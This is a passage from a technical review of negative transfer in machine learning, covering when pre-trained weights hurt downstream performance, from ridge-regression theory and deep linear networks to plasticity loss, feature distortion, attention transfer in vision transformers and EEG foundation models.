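Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = a/(a + b), where the error is ab/(a + b), which is smaller than both a and b. In the example, the best blend for the large model puts two thirds of the weight on the source and has an error of 0.067. The best blend for the small model puts one third on the source and has an error of 0.033. With these blends, the source helps both models, including the small one it had hurt.

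A blend does worse than training from scratch when the share q exceeds 2a/(a + b), which is two thirds for the small model. The best share for the large model is also two thirds, so that share gives the small model no benefit, and any larger share hurts it.

Fine-tuning for a limited time produces the same kind of blend. With this design, each step of gradient descent moves every weight the same fraction of the remaining distance to its scratch value. If that fraction is 1%, the best stopping point is about 40 steps for the large model and 109 for the small one. If both stop after 20 steps, pre-training lowers the large model's error from 0.200 to 0.074 but raises the small model's from 0.050 to 0.069. A shared schedule can therefore make pre-training help one model and hurt the other, even when tuning the stopping point separately for each would let it help both. If both train until they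 converge, the source has no effect.

The best share depends on b, which is unknown in advance. We can estimate b from the target data because the squared distance between the scratch weights and the source weights is a + b on average.

### Shrinking the scratch model too

The comparison so far has been uneven, because only the pre-trained model is pulled towards a starting point. The scratch model can be trained with ridge regression, known in deep learning as weight decay, which pulls its weights towards zero by penalising their squared size. Zero then serves as the scratch model's starting point, at squared distance c = |w|² from the target, and the best error is ac/(a + c).

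Because ax/(a + x) increases with x, ab/(a + b) is larger than ac/(a + c) only when b is larger than c. Transfer therefore hurts only when the source is further from the target than zero is. The table continues the example with c = 1.

| Method | Error with 200 weights | Error with 50 weights |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Source weights unchanged | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| From scratch, best shrinkage towards zero | 0.167 | 0.048 |
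| Best shrinkage towards the source | 0.067 | 0.033 |

The condition no longer depends on the number of weights, the noise or the sample size. With c = 1 both models gain, and with c below 0.1 both would lose. For pre-training to help one architecture and hurt the other, the source weights must be closer to the target weights than zero is in one architecture and further away in the other. The reversal therefore has to come from how each architecture represents the two tasks. If the source and target weight vectors have the same length, pre-training helps only when the angle between them is below 60 degrees.

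In *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, Hedges (2025) proved a more general condition that includes the noise in the source model. When inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the condition doesn't depend on the amount of target data, so if transfer beats training from scratch with 10 target examples, it also does so with 10,000. This differs from the first calculation, where more data turned a gain into a loss, because that calculation kept the source weights fixed and used no shrinkage in the scratch model.

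Target data matter again when the inputs are correlated or have unequal variances, because the examples then determine some weights better than others. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) studies a case in which the source and target have the same true weights but spread their variance differently over the inputs. If the source dataset is too small relative to the target dataset, adding it doesn't make the error fall any faster as data accumulate. In another range of sizes, using both datasets makes the error fall faster than using either alone.

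The length of the source vector matters as well as its direction. Suppose the source and target vectors both have length 1 and are 75 degrees apart. The squared distance between them is 1.48, while the squared distance from zero to the target is 1, so the source is worse than zero. Multiplying the source by 0.26 reduces its squared distance to 0.93, which is slightly better than zero. The best multiple of the source can never be worse than zero, because zero is itself a multiple of the source.

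For the same reason, the source model that transfers best is usually not the one that performs best on its own task. Stronger regularisation in pre-training makes the source weights smaller. In Hedges's simulation, when the ideal multiple was 0.8, the best penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the best penalty for the source task. Small neural networks behaved similarly. In one trained on handwritten digits, source accuracy peaked at a weight decay of about 0.00001, while accuracy on the new digits peaked at about 0.01.

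### Regions of loss in a solvable network

*Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2024) extends this analysis to deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn with no nonlinear step in between. These networks can represent only linear functions, but they still learn features during training. The source and target functions are weight vectors of length 1 separated by an angle θ, the inputs have the same distribution in both tasks, and the source data are unlimited.

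When training starts from very small weights, pre-training compresses the network's features into a single direction, that of the source function. If the features are then frozen and only the last layer trains, the expected error with n examples is:

sin²θ + (s² + sin²θ) / (n − 2)

The last term vanishes as n grows, but sin²θ stays, because no last layer can recover the part of the target that the features lack. A network trained from scratch on more examples than inputs has error s²/(n/d − 1), which falls towards zero as n grows. Frozen features therefore do worse than training from scratch when n/d exceeds 1 + s²/sin²θ. With 500 inputs, a noise variance of 0.04 and an angle of 22.5 degrees, that happens at about 637 examples.

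Tahir and colleagues proved that any ridge penalty on the last layer increases the error. The features contain only one direction, so the penalty can only shrink the useful part that remains.

Transfer can also look better than it should. When the number of examples is close to the number of inputs, the network trained from scratch overfits the noise so severely that its error goes to infinity. Pre-training then shows a gain even if the source is at right angles to the target and its features are useless. The gain comes from comparison with a bad baseline, as with the brain-recording model whose scratch network failed to train.

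For fine-tuning, the change in error relative to training from scratch has a simple form:

gain = (1 − n/d)(2 cos θ − 1) when n is at most d, and 0 when n is larger

When there are fewer examples (n) than input dimensions (d), the data leave a fraction 1 − n/d of the directions undetermined. In those directions, the fine-tuned network stays near the source and the scratch network stays near zero. Pre-training therefore lowers the error when the angle between source and target is below 60 degrees and raises it when the angle is larger, which matches the condition from ridge regression. When n = d/2, a source at 45 degrees lowers the error by 0.21 and one at 75 degrees raises it by 0.24.

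The same work casts doubt on predicting transfer from how similar the datasets are. If the target function is the source function multiplied by −10, the labels look very different, but the frozen features suit both functions equally well. Tahir and colleagues proved that two tasks can share all their features and still be arbitrarily far apart on standard measures of distance between distributions.

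They also tested transfer with frozen features in a nonlinear network of 1,000 neurons. The target function came from a network of 100 neurons, and they removed some of those neurons to build the source function. Removing more neurons raised the error floor for transfer. The error from training from scratch fell roughly as n to the power −1.18. The point where it crossed the floor predicted where transfer began to hurt, and the prediction was more accurate with larger datasets.

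### Several pre-trained models

In practice the source model is estimated from limited data, and its errors carry over to the target. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (Boharon and Dar, 2026) accounts for these errors and allows m pre-trained models. The method fits the target data with a penalty on the distance from each pre-trained model. The baseline is ridge regression with the best possible penalty, which in this setting is the best possible estimate without transfer. Negative transfer is still possible because the method always pulls the estimate towards the pre-trained models and can't switch to pulling it towards zero, as ridge regression does.

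When the source weights are the target weights plus random differences, transfer helps if:

D + d·s₀² / (|d − n₀| − 1) < c·(m + (m − 1)(1 − ρ))

D is the average squared distance between the true source and target weights, s₀² is the noise variance in the source data, and n₀ is the number of source examples per model. As before, c is the average squared length of the target weights. The factor ρ is 1 if there are at least as many source examples as weights, and n₀/d otherwise. With one model, the right-hand side is c, so the condition again compares the source with zero.

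The next table shows what the condition implies when D = 0.5, s₀² = 0.5 and c = 1.

| Weights (d) | Source examples (n₀) | Left-hand side | Models needed for a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 100 | 110 | 6.06 | 7 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.52 | 2 |
| 50 | 110 | 0.92 | 1 |

In the second and fourth rows, which both use 110 source examples, one pre-trained model helps when there are 50 weights and hurts when there are 100. Unlike in the first example, the larger model does worse here, because its source estimate is so noisy. The noise is worst when the numbers of weights and source examples are nearly equal. *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose* (Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk, 2021) had already shown this with a single model. Transfer from a closely related task beat tuned ridge regression except when the two numbers were nearly equal.

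Using more pre-trained models averages out noise but not every error. When a source model has more weights (d) than training examples (n₀), its learned weights are too small on average, by the factor n₀/d, and all the models share this bias. Boharon and Dar show that rescaling the weights removes the bias but increases the variance, so rescaling can help only if the number of models, m, is larger than 1 + d/n₀.

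### Why larger pre-trained models need less target data

These results all treat the pre-trained model as a point that the target model starts from or stays near. In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) instead split the pre-trained network into a feature extractor and a head, and insert a small trainable network, called an adapter, between them. They call the target function "caulkable" if the network with some adapter from a given class can reproduce it to within a small error.

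The target data then only have to teach the adapter. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error falls at least as fast as:

n^(−r), where r = 2αβ / (2αβ + 1)

Here β is larger for simpler classes of adapter, and α, at most 1, measures how smoothly the head responds to its input. With α = 1, an adapter class with β = 0.5 gives r = 0.5, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller error takes 100 times as much target data. With β = 2, r = 0.8, and the same guarantee takes about 18 times as much.

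Earlier bounds had the form m^(−α) + n^(−β), where m is now the number of source examples, n is the number of target examples, and the constants are unrelated to those above. More source data shrank the first term but did not change how fast the second term fell with more target data. With caulking, that rate improves if pre-training on more data leaves a simpler gap to fill.

Fukuchi and colleagues adapted two image networks to clip art. The larger one, with 68 million weights, did best with a single-layer adapter, while the one with 26 million needed a deeper adapter. This fits the theory only loosely, because the theorem concerns the amount of source data and the experiment varied network size.

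The result is an upper bound on the error, so it can't prove that pre-training hurts. It also assumes that a suitable adapter exists, and Fukuchi and colleagues leave open how to train a model that guarantees one. If none exists, no amount of data can recover the missing part of the target function, much like the sin²θ floor for frozen features. Two architectures with the same pre-training could differ in whether such an adapter exists.

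### Where deep networks differ

The distance b has a clear meaning in linear regression because each set of weights computes a different function. In a deep network, reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections leaves every output the same, so two networks can behave identically with very different weights. The distance between weights therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much two tasks differ, and it can't be compared across architectures. The formulas explain how graph networks could respond to the same pre-training in opposite ways, but nobody could have used them to predict that GIN would gain and GAT would lose.

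Linear regression with more examples than weights also has a single best solution, which training reaches from any starting weights. Deep networks usually have many solutions that fit the training data, and the starting weights influence which one training finds. Harm from pre-training can therefore persist through long fine-tuning, as it does in the solvable network with few examples. GAT's large drop in performance in chemistry could be harm of this kind, though the experiments don't test this.

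Pre-training can also hurt nonlinear networks in ways that regression doesn't capture. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network that inherits some of its filters from a source network. Each input contains noise and a signal, part of which is common to both tasks. They proved that when the common part is weak, a well-trained source network can make the target network worse than training from scratch, because the inherited filters have grown large and amplify the target task's noise instead of its signal. A large, clean source dataset doesn't prevent this. On real photographs, though, inheriting weights helped every pair of convolutional networks they compared.

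The calculations above also leave out how hard it is to reach a good solution. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026) studies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pre-trained weights and trains a small correction to them. In the paper's model, the target depends on a single direction in the input, and the pre-trained weights already contain a fraction μ of that direction. In the linear case, the signal that guides the correction is proportional to 1 − μ. Better pre-training lowers the starting error but weakens the signal, so the correction takes longer to find its direction.

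This happens even though the source and target are perfectly aligned and the labels have no noise, so neither bias nor variance accounts for it. In tests with a vision transformer, later pre-training checkpoints could be more accurate on the source task but do worse on the downstream task after LoRA. The tests compared later checkpoints with earlier ones, not with a model trained from scratch, so they show that pre-training can go on too long, which is a weaker finding than negative transfer.

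## What inside the network makes pre-trained weights a bad starting point?

Pre-trained weights can lead a deep network to a worse solution than random ones would. To explain this, researchers have suggested that the weights lie in a region that fine-tuning can't leave, that long pre-training makes a network harder to train, that too many neurons stop responding, or that fine-tuning damages good pre-trained features.

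### A region that fine-tuning doesn't leave

A network's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, depends on its weights. Researchers picture the loss as the height of a landscape, where training moves downhill from the starting weights and low regions are called basins. If pre-training leaves the weights in a basin that is poor for the downstream task, they may stay there during fine-tuning, while a randomly initialised network may reach a better one.

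Farazpay and Bora (2026), in *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, proposed this explanation for negative transfer in physics simulation. Their networks learn to predict how a quantity governed by a partial differential equation changes over time. They used five families of equations and chose three as targets. For each target, they pre-trained a network on the other four families and fine-tuned it on up to 16 simulated runs of the target equation.

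They also pre-trained the same architecture on artificial data. One version learned a random but fixed smooth transformation with no physics in it. Another was trained on smooth inputs paired with unrelated smooth outputs, which left no rule to learn, and a third was trained on white noise. The table gives the error on unseen runs after fine-tuning on 16 runs, relative to the size of the true solution. A network that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

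| Target equation | Scratch | Other equations | Random smooth rule | Unrelated pairs | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (steepening waves) | 0.094 | 0.186 | 0.088 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Korteweg–de Vries (shallow-water waves) | 0.427 | 0.473 | 0.428 | 0.797 | 0.994 |
| Allen–Cahn (separating materials) | 0.055 | 0.185 | 0.048 | 1.184 | 1.370 |

Pre-training on real equations increased the error for all three targets and more than tripled it for Allen–Cahn. Pre-training on the random rule made no clear difference for two targets and helped slightly with the third. Networks that had no rule to learn in pre-training never recovered. Pre-training on related equations did help when data were very scarce. With a single Korteweg–de Vries run, it lowered the error from 0.632 to 0.525, but by four runs it raised the error instead.

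Farazpay and Bora checked whether fine-tuning had been too short. For Burgers, they extended it from 150 to 450 passes through the data, and the errors stayed at 0.186 with pre-training and 0.094 without. They suggest that the results depend on "basin compatibility", meaning whether fine-tuning can adapt the weights from where pre-training leaves them.

This is an inference, since they didn't measure the loss surface. They used the same peak learning rate throughout, and a higher one might have moved the weights out of a poor basin even though longer training didn't. The errors are also all for unseen runs, so they don't show whether the network is stuck in a poor basin, which should give a high training loss, or fits its 16 runs well but generalises badly.

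The standard way to look for basins is an interpolation test. In 2020, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, applied it to networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The test takes two trained networks of the same architecture, with weights w₁ and w₂, and builds a series of blends:

w(λ) = (1 − λ)w₁ + λw₂, for λ from 0 to 1

If accuracy stays high for every blend of the two networks' weights, the networks share a basin. If it drops in the middle, there is a barrier between them.

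Blending the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights did not reduce performance on photographs, quick sketches or chest X-rays, and some blends did slightly better than either network. Blending two networks trained from scratch clearly reduced performance, even when they had started from the same random weights.

Pre-training helped on all of these tasks, so staying in one basin isn't a fault in itself. The test shows whether two networks share a basin, but not whether that basin is good. A barrier between a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch means little, because two networks trained from scratch also have one between them. For the differential equations, it would be more useful to fine-tune several networks from the same pre-trained weights. If they all ended up in one basin with a high training loss, and larger steps got them out of it, that would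 directly support the basin explanation.

### Lost ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, meaning it becomes harder to train. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes this as continued optimisation making a network harder to adapt even while its training loss improves.

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2020) documented a simple form of the problem. When new data arrive, an engineer can continue training the existing model on them, which is called a warm start, or train a new model from scratch on the old and new data together. The warm-started model generalises worse even when the old and new data are of exactly the same kind, so the harm doesn't require a mismatch between tasks.

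Gutstein, Lance and Shakkottai (2021), in *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?*, tested how much pre-training is too much. They trained two convolutional networks, WRN-28-10 and VGG16, on 65 classes of living things from CIFAR-100, and saved each network after every 10 passes through the data, up to 200. They then replaced the last layer of each saved network and fine-tuned the network on 35 classes of non-living things, with only 10 images per class. The saved network that did best on living things was not the best one to fine-tune.

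One possible reason is that the network had become too specialised for its source task. One experiment tested this by using the same classes for pre-training and retraining. A WRN-28-10 was pre-trained on 500 images per class, then its last layer was reset and the network was retrained on 10 images per class. If specialisation were the only problem, the network should have done well, because the classes were the same. But it scored below a randomly initialised network on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

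The problem seems to be how the network responds to further training. The network is unlikely to lack the necessary knowledge, since it had just classified the same classes well. A probe on its frozen features would presumably have classified them well too, though Gutstein and colleagues don't report one.

The decline in transfer coincided with scheduled drops in the learning rate, and when Gutstein and colleagues postponed those drops, the decline came later too. The decline also depended on the amount of training. It disappeared when they cut the Tiny ImageNet source data to 50 images per class. Showing each of those images ten times per pass brought it back and made the result worse than training from scratch, even though this added no new images.

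Neyshabur and colleagues found that fine-tuned accuracy rose and then levelled off as ImageNet pre-training went on, so they could start from an earlier checkpoint without losing accuracy. Their downstream datasets were much larger, though, and Gutstein and colleagues found that the amount of pre-training mattered less with 50 or 250 images per class.

Newer studies report loss of plasticity in much larger models. According to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), language models with more than 100 million parameters can lose the ability to adapt efficiently to new text, even when the mix of languages in training never changes. Making the models larger delayed the problem but did not prevent it.

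*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes nine versions of a one-billion-parameter model, pre-trained with three strengths of weight decay and three learning rates. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay led to better scores after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. The model that was best before fine-tuning wasn't always the best afterwards. This agrees with Hedges's finding that stronger regularisation in pre-training can improve transfer.

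These comparisons between pre-trained models can't show that any of them is worse than random weights. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) compares pre-trained and random weights on memorising arbitrary pairings, a task where knowledge of language is no use. Models that started from pre-trained weights learned the pairings less efficiently than models that started from random ones.

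In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026) identify saturated weights as a problem in pre-trained image networks. These weights have such small gradients that fine-tuning hardly changes them, and they propose re-initialising selected weights before fine-tuning.

### Neurons that stop responding

A ReLU neuron whose input is negative for every example outputs zero and has zero gradient, so training can't change its incoming weights. If pre-training leaves many neurons in this state, the network has less capacity for the downstream task.

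In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment that removes relatedness as a factor. They pre-trained networks on photographs with random labels, which a network can only memorise, and then fine-tuned them on different photographs.

Pre-training VGG16 on CIFAR-10 sped up fine-tuning in one set-up and slowed it down in another. The first used 5 random classes and 120 passes through the data, while the second used 50 classes, 80 passes and slightly larger initial weights. Both led to lower final test accuracy on real labels than training from scratch, so both are negative transfer if the measure is final accuracy.

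Maennel and colleagues traced the speed-up mainly to the early layers. They proved that, for idealised data, training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights with the main directions in which the images vary. They then replaced the trained filters of a small network with new random ones that had the same covariance. The new filters reproduced almost all of the speed-up, so it came mainly from the filters' covariance and did not require knowledge of particular images.

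The slowdown came from the later layers. Maennel and colleagues counted how many unseen images activated each neuron before pre-training, after it and after fine-tuning. The two set-ups looked the same at the start, but in the slow one, activity in the later layers fell abruptly when fine-tuning began and didn't recover. In a small network, widening the last hidden layer from 64 to 1,024 neurons reduced the slowdown, which fits this explanation, though wider layers tend to help for other reasons too.

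Architecture appeared to matter on ImageNet. Every ResNet18 run trained faster after pre-training on random labels, while some VGG16 runs trained faster and others slower. In the experiments with the least data, only ResNet18 benefited. ResNet18 has skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block, and earlier work suggests that these help prevent inactive neurons.

However, Maennel and colleagues scaled only VGG16's weights back to their original size after pre-training, which tends to enlarge weights and so changes the effective learning rate in fine-tuning. They left ResNet18's weights alone because they saw no obvious way to rescale them without changing the network's predictions. They acknowledge that this difference may explain why ResNet18 gained so consistently.

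### Good features that fine-tuning damages

Fine-tuning can damage good pre-trained features, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues argued in 2022 in *Fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and underperform out-of-distribution*. They focused on test data that differ from the downstream training data, where fine-tuning can do worse than a probe on frozen features.

For example, suppose a linear network computes one feature from two inputs, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by an output weight v. The right answer is x₁ + x₂, and pre-training has already found b₁ = b₂ = 1. In every downstream training example, x₂ happens to be 0. The output weight is new, so it starts at a random value such as 0.2.

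With frozen features, training changes only v, which goes to 1, and the network then predicts every input correctly. Full fine-tuning also changes b₁ and stops once v·b₁ = 1, where the training error is zero. With small steps, this happens at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.26. But b₂ is still 1, because its gradient is proportional to x₂, which is 0 in the training data. For a new example with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network predicts 0.79 when the answer is 1.

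*FACT* (2026) shows that, in linear networks generally, fine-tuning adapts the features to a poor output layer only in the directions that the training inputs cover and leaves them unchanged in all others.

One common remedy is to train the probe before fine-tuning. In the example, v would already be 1 when fine-tuning began, so nothing else would need to move. But *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that longer probing makes the features move less during fine-tuning, and that features that hardly move can leave the downstream classes overlapping.

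Probing first may not protect the features at all. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) measures distortion by retraining only the output weights on data from the pre-training task after fine-tuning. The error is high if fine-tuning has destroyed features that the old task needed. In a simulated network with 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, probing first caused about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty on moving away from the pre-trained weights kept distortion low, and training with two very different learning speeds caused almost none.

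Like the overwriting suggested for GAT, distortion can explain why the benefit of pre-training disappears, but it doesn't easily explain why a pre-trained model would do worse than one trained from scratch. In the linear example, nothing in training from scratch would lead a network to the correct b₂ either. MOMENT-B's results on muscle recordings look like distortion, since it did worse after fine-tuning than with frozen features. But its baseline trained from scratch beat both, so keeping the pre-trained features intact would still have left it worse than that baseline.

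### Measuring how much changed

Weight drift is the distance between a network's weights before and after fine-tuning. On clip art, Neyshabur and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks ended about 157 units from the ImageNet weights, while networks trained from scratch ended about 812 units from them. A large drift can mean either damage or repair, as with GAT on graphs.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares what two networks compute at a given layer. Researchers run both networks on the same examples and store the outputs in tables X and Y, with one row per example, after subtracting each column's mean. Then:

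CKA = ‖Y'X‖² / (‖X'X‖ · ‖Y'Y‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the two tables differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Reordering a layer's neurons therefore doesn't change CKA, although it can make weight drift look large.

On chest X-rays, two networks fine-tuned from the same weights had a CKA similarity of 0.67 at the first layer and 0.16 at the last block. Two networks trained from scratch had a similarity below 0.05 in every layer, even though both were accurate. Low similarity therefore doesn't mean a network is bad. CKA would also miss a problem of scale, like the one that inflated the gains measured with a short probe on graphs.

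### Changing the weights and testing again

Drift and similarity describe a change without showing that it caused a loss. Altering the weights on purpose gives stronger evidence.

Neyshabur and colleagues took a fine-tuned network, reset one layer or block to its value before fine-tuning and kept the rest as trained. Accuracy fell most when they reset the layers nearest the output. A large drop can mean that the network depends on what fine-tuning changed in that layer, but layers learn to work together, so it can also come from mixing an old layer with new ones. Gutstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yosinski and colleagues in which keeping the lower and middle layers of a pre-trained network gave worse results than keeping only the lower layers or nearly all of them.

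A related method transfers only some of the pre-trained weights and starts the rest at random. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used it on very small transformers in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*. They pre-trained the models on sequences produced by simple programs, then fine-tuned all the weights on other tasks. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The table shows mean accuracy over ten seeds.

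| Pre-training task | Downstream task | Scratch | All weights | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | Sorting numbers | 82.7 | 19.9 | 91.3 | 74.5 |
| Simulating a stack | Sorting numbers | 82.7 | 21.3 | 77.5 | 71.0 |
| Removing duplicates | Sorting numbers | 82.7 | 93.5 | 98.1 | 73.5 |
| Copying a sequence | Looking up a value | 11.3 | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Copying a sequence | Adding reversed numbers | 76.4 | 42.7 | 45.2 | 71.7 |

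Pre-training on copying lowered the network's sorting score by 63 points, but its attention weights alone were a better starting point than random ones. The useful and harmful weights can therefore be in different parts of the same network. Where they are also depends on the downstream task, since for reversed addition most of the harm came with the attention weights.

The cause of the collapse on sorting is harder to locate. The MLP weights alone lowered the score by only 8 points, less than the spread of 11.6 between scratch runs, so neither part reproduces the loss by itself. The two may do harm only in combination. The embeddings, the vectors that represent the symbols, could also be the source. Full transfer carried them over, or gave every symbol the same average vector when the two tasks' symbols didn't correspond, while both partial versions started with random embeddings. Networks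 pre-trained on eight kinds of nested brackets, which have no counterpart among the numbers, reached 98.7% on sorting, so the average vector isn't always harmful.

Randomly shuffling the weights within each layer before fine-tuning tests whether their size or their arrangement matters, because it keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. On the task of looking up a value, shuffling lowered the best pre-trained network's score from 98.9% to 17.2%, close to the 11.3% reached by training from scratch, so the benefit depended on the arrangement. On sorting, the score fell only from 98.7% to 94.2%, which suggests that much of the gain from pre-training came from weights of a suitable size.

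Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the weights only in their most successful transfers, not in failures such as copying followed by sorting. If a shuffled network from a failed transfer also did worse than one trained from scratch, the size of the weights would be enough to cause harm, and rescaling them might be enough to fix it.

Pre-trained attention is often sharp, meaning that each position draws on only a few others. As another control, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026, *Procedural Pretraining*) trained networks with a penalty that sharpened attention in general, but this didn't reproduce the benefits of pre-training.

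They also found that pre-training can help larger models overall even when some of the transferred weights are unhelpful. A language model that received all the pre-trained weights needed 55% of the usual amount of web text to match a baseline without this extra pre-training, while one that received only the MLP weights needed 42%. On undocumented code, by contrast, transferring only the attention weights worked best.

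### Ruling out explanations one by one

In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used two methods to transfer only the attention from a pre-trained vision transformer (the teacher) to a randomly initialised one (the student). In attention copy, the student receives the teacher's attention weights and keeps them frozen. In attention distillation, an extra training penalty pushes the student to match the teacher in how strongly each image patch attends to the others.

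In one study, researchers transferred attention from 20 teachers in 11 model families to the same standard student, which then trained on ImageNet. Attention from seven families beat training from scratch, by up to 13.9 points. Attention from the other four (DINOv2, DINOv2 with extra tokens, CLIP and BEiTv2) did worse than training from scratch, by up to 5.1 points. This harm doesn't extend to ordinary pre-training, because transferring all the weights of these teachers still helped.

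Short training did not cause the losses for DINOv2, since they persisted when training ran for 100 passes through the data instead of 20. They also appeared on photographs of plants and animals. Changing the formula for the distillation penalty didn't help, and strengthening the penalty made the losses worse.

Qin and colleagues then looked for something the failing teachers' pre-training had in common, but each candidate had a counterexample. CLIP and SigLIP2 both learned from images paired with text, but only SigLIP2 succeeded. BEiTv2 and MAE learned in similar ways, by filling in hidden patches, but only MAE succeeded. They also tested whether the failing teachers had worse attention, by checking how well it picked out the main object in a photograph. DeiT scored 51.6 and DINOv2 scored 69.8, yet DeiT's attention transferred well and DINOv2's didn't.

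The researchers then transferred only some of the weights to narrow down the source of the problem. Starting a student from DINOv2's MLP weights raised its score by 3.9 points, while starting it from the attention weights lowered it by 1.6. In the distilled students, attention matched the teacher's almost perfectly in the first nine layers and diverged sharply in the last three. But a student given only the first nine layers still did worse than one trained from scratch, and no other subset of layers fixed the problem.

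Each of the four failing families had at least one component that the standard student lacked. DINOv2 uses LayerScale, which multiplies each block's output by learned factors. CLIP has an extra normalisation layer, and BEiTv2 has both LayerScale and a relative position bias, which adjusts attention according to how far apart two patches are. Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the student, with random weights. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the same student trained without a teacher.

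| Teacher | Added to the student | Attention copy | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | Nothing | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| DINOv2-S | LayerScale | +13.7 | +10.2 |
| BEiTv2-B | Nothing | −4.5 | −1.7 |
| BEiTv2-B | LayerScale | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| BEiTv2-B | Relative position bias | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| BEiTv2-B | Both | +17.9 | +10.2 |

The same pre-trained attention can therefore hurt or help depending on the student's design. The added components alone don't explain the gain, because adding LayerScale without a teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 63.1% to 60.1%. The DINOv2 student with copied attention still beat the 63.1% baseline by more than 10 points. BEiTv2 needed both of its components, which suggests that attention weights can depend on all the components around them during pre-training.

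The counterexamples rule out single features of the pre-training recipe as the explanation, but not combinations of them. To settle this, Qin and colleagues propose pre-training two teachers that differ only in these features and transferring attention from both to the standard student. They haven't run this experiment, partly because the original training data for DINOv2 and CLIP aren't public.

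## Does the pre-training task teach what the downstream task needs?

The explanations in the last section concern the weights that pre-training produces, but the trouble may start earlier, with the pre-training objective, which is the error that the network is trained to reduce. A network trained to fill in hidden stretches of a signal learns whatever helps it do that. If the downstream task depends on something else in the signal, the network can become very good at its objective and gain nothing for the task, a problem called objective mismatch.

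Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026), in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, tested the idea on brain recordings. They collected 34 datasets and 23 published configurations of EEG encoders, the networks that turn a recording into features. They compared each frozen encoder with a random-weight copy by training the same kind of small classifier on both. No person's recordings appeared in both the training and test data.

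The datasets fall mainly into five families. In sleep staging, the classifier labels each four-second window with a stage of sleep. Clinical tasks include telling normal recordings from abnormal ones. In motor imagery, the classifier identifies which movement a person is imagining. Event-related potentials (ERPs) are brief responses to an event such as a flash, so their timing matters. In the fifth family, a person looks at a light that flickers at a fixed rate, and the brain's activity oscillates at the same rate. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance.

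| Task family | Random weights | Pre-trained | Gain | 95% interval | Gain when both classifiers also get signal descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging | 0.269 | 0.431 | +0.162 | +0.094 to +0.281 | +0.007 |
| Clinical | 0.258 | 0.363 | +0.105 | +0.051 to +0.171 | +0.002 |
| Flickering lights | 0.120 | 0.175 | +0.055 | −0.0003 to +0.118 | +0.002 |
| Motor imagery | 0.075 | 0.104 | +0.029 | −0.007 to +0.069 | 0.000 |
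| ERPs | 0.018 | 0.015 | −0.002 | −0.015 to +0.012 | 0.000 |

Only the gains for sleep and clinical tasks are clearly above zero. The ERP figure is too close to zero to count as negative transfer, and pre-training made almost no difference there. For 16 of the 19 encoders with results in all five families, the average gain was larger on sleep and clinical tasks than on motor imagery and ERPs.

### Room that pre-training doesn't use

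Small gains on motor imagery and ERPs would mean little if those tasks couldn't be decoded from these recordings, so Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained EEGNetv4, a convolutional network with only a few thousand weights, from scratch on the same windows. It scored 0.41 on motor imagery, where the pre-trained encoders averaged 0.10, and 0.26 on ERPs, where they averaged 0.02. Pre-training closed 9% of the gap between the random copies and EEGNetv4 on motor imagery and none of it on ERPs, compared with 63% on both sleep and clinical tasks. A ceiling effect can't explain this pattern, because motor imagery had more room to improve than sleep staging.

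The frozen weights aren't the reason either, at least for REVE-base, a large transformer and the only encoder tested this way. With fine-tuning, the pre-trained version gained 0.05 and the random copy gained 0.06, so the gap stayed about the same. The fine-tuned encoder still didn't beat EEGNetv4 on motor imagery or ERPs. Widening the frequency range changed the gains by at most 0.01.

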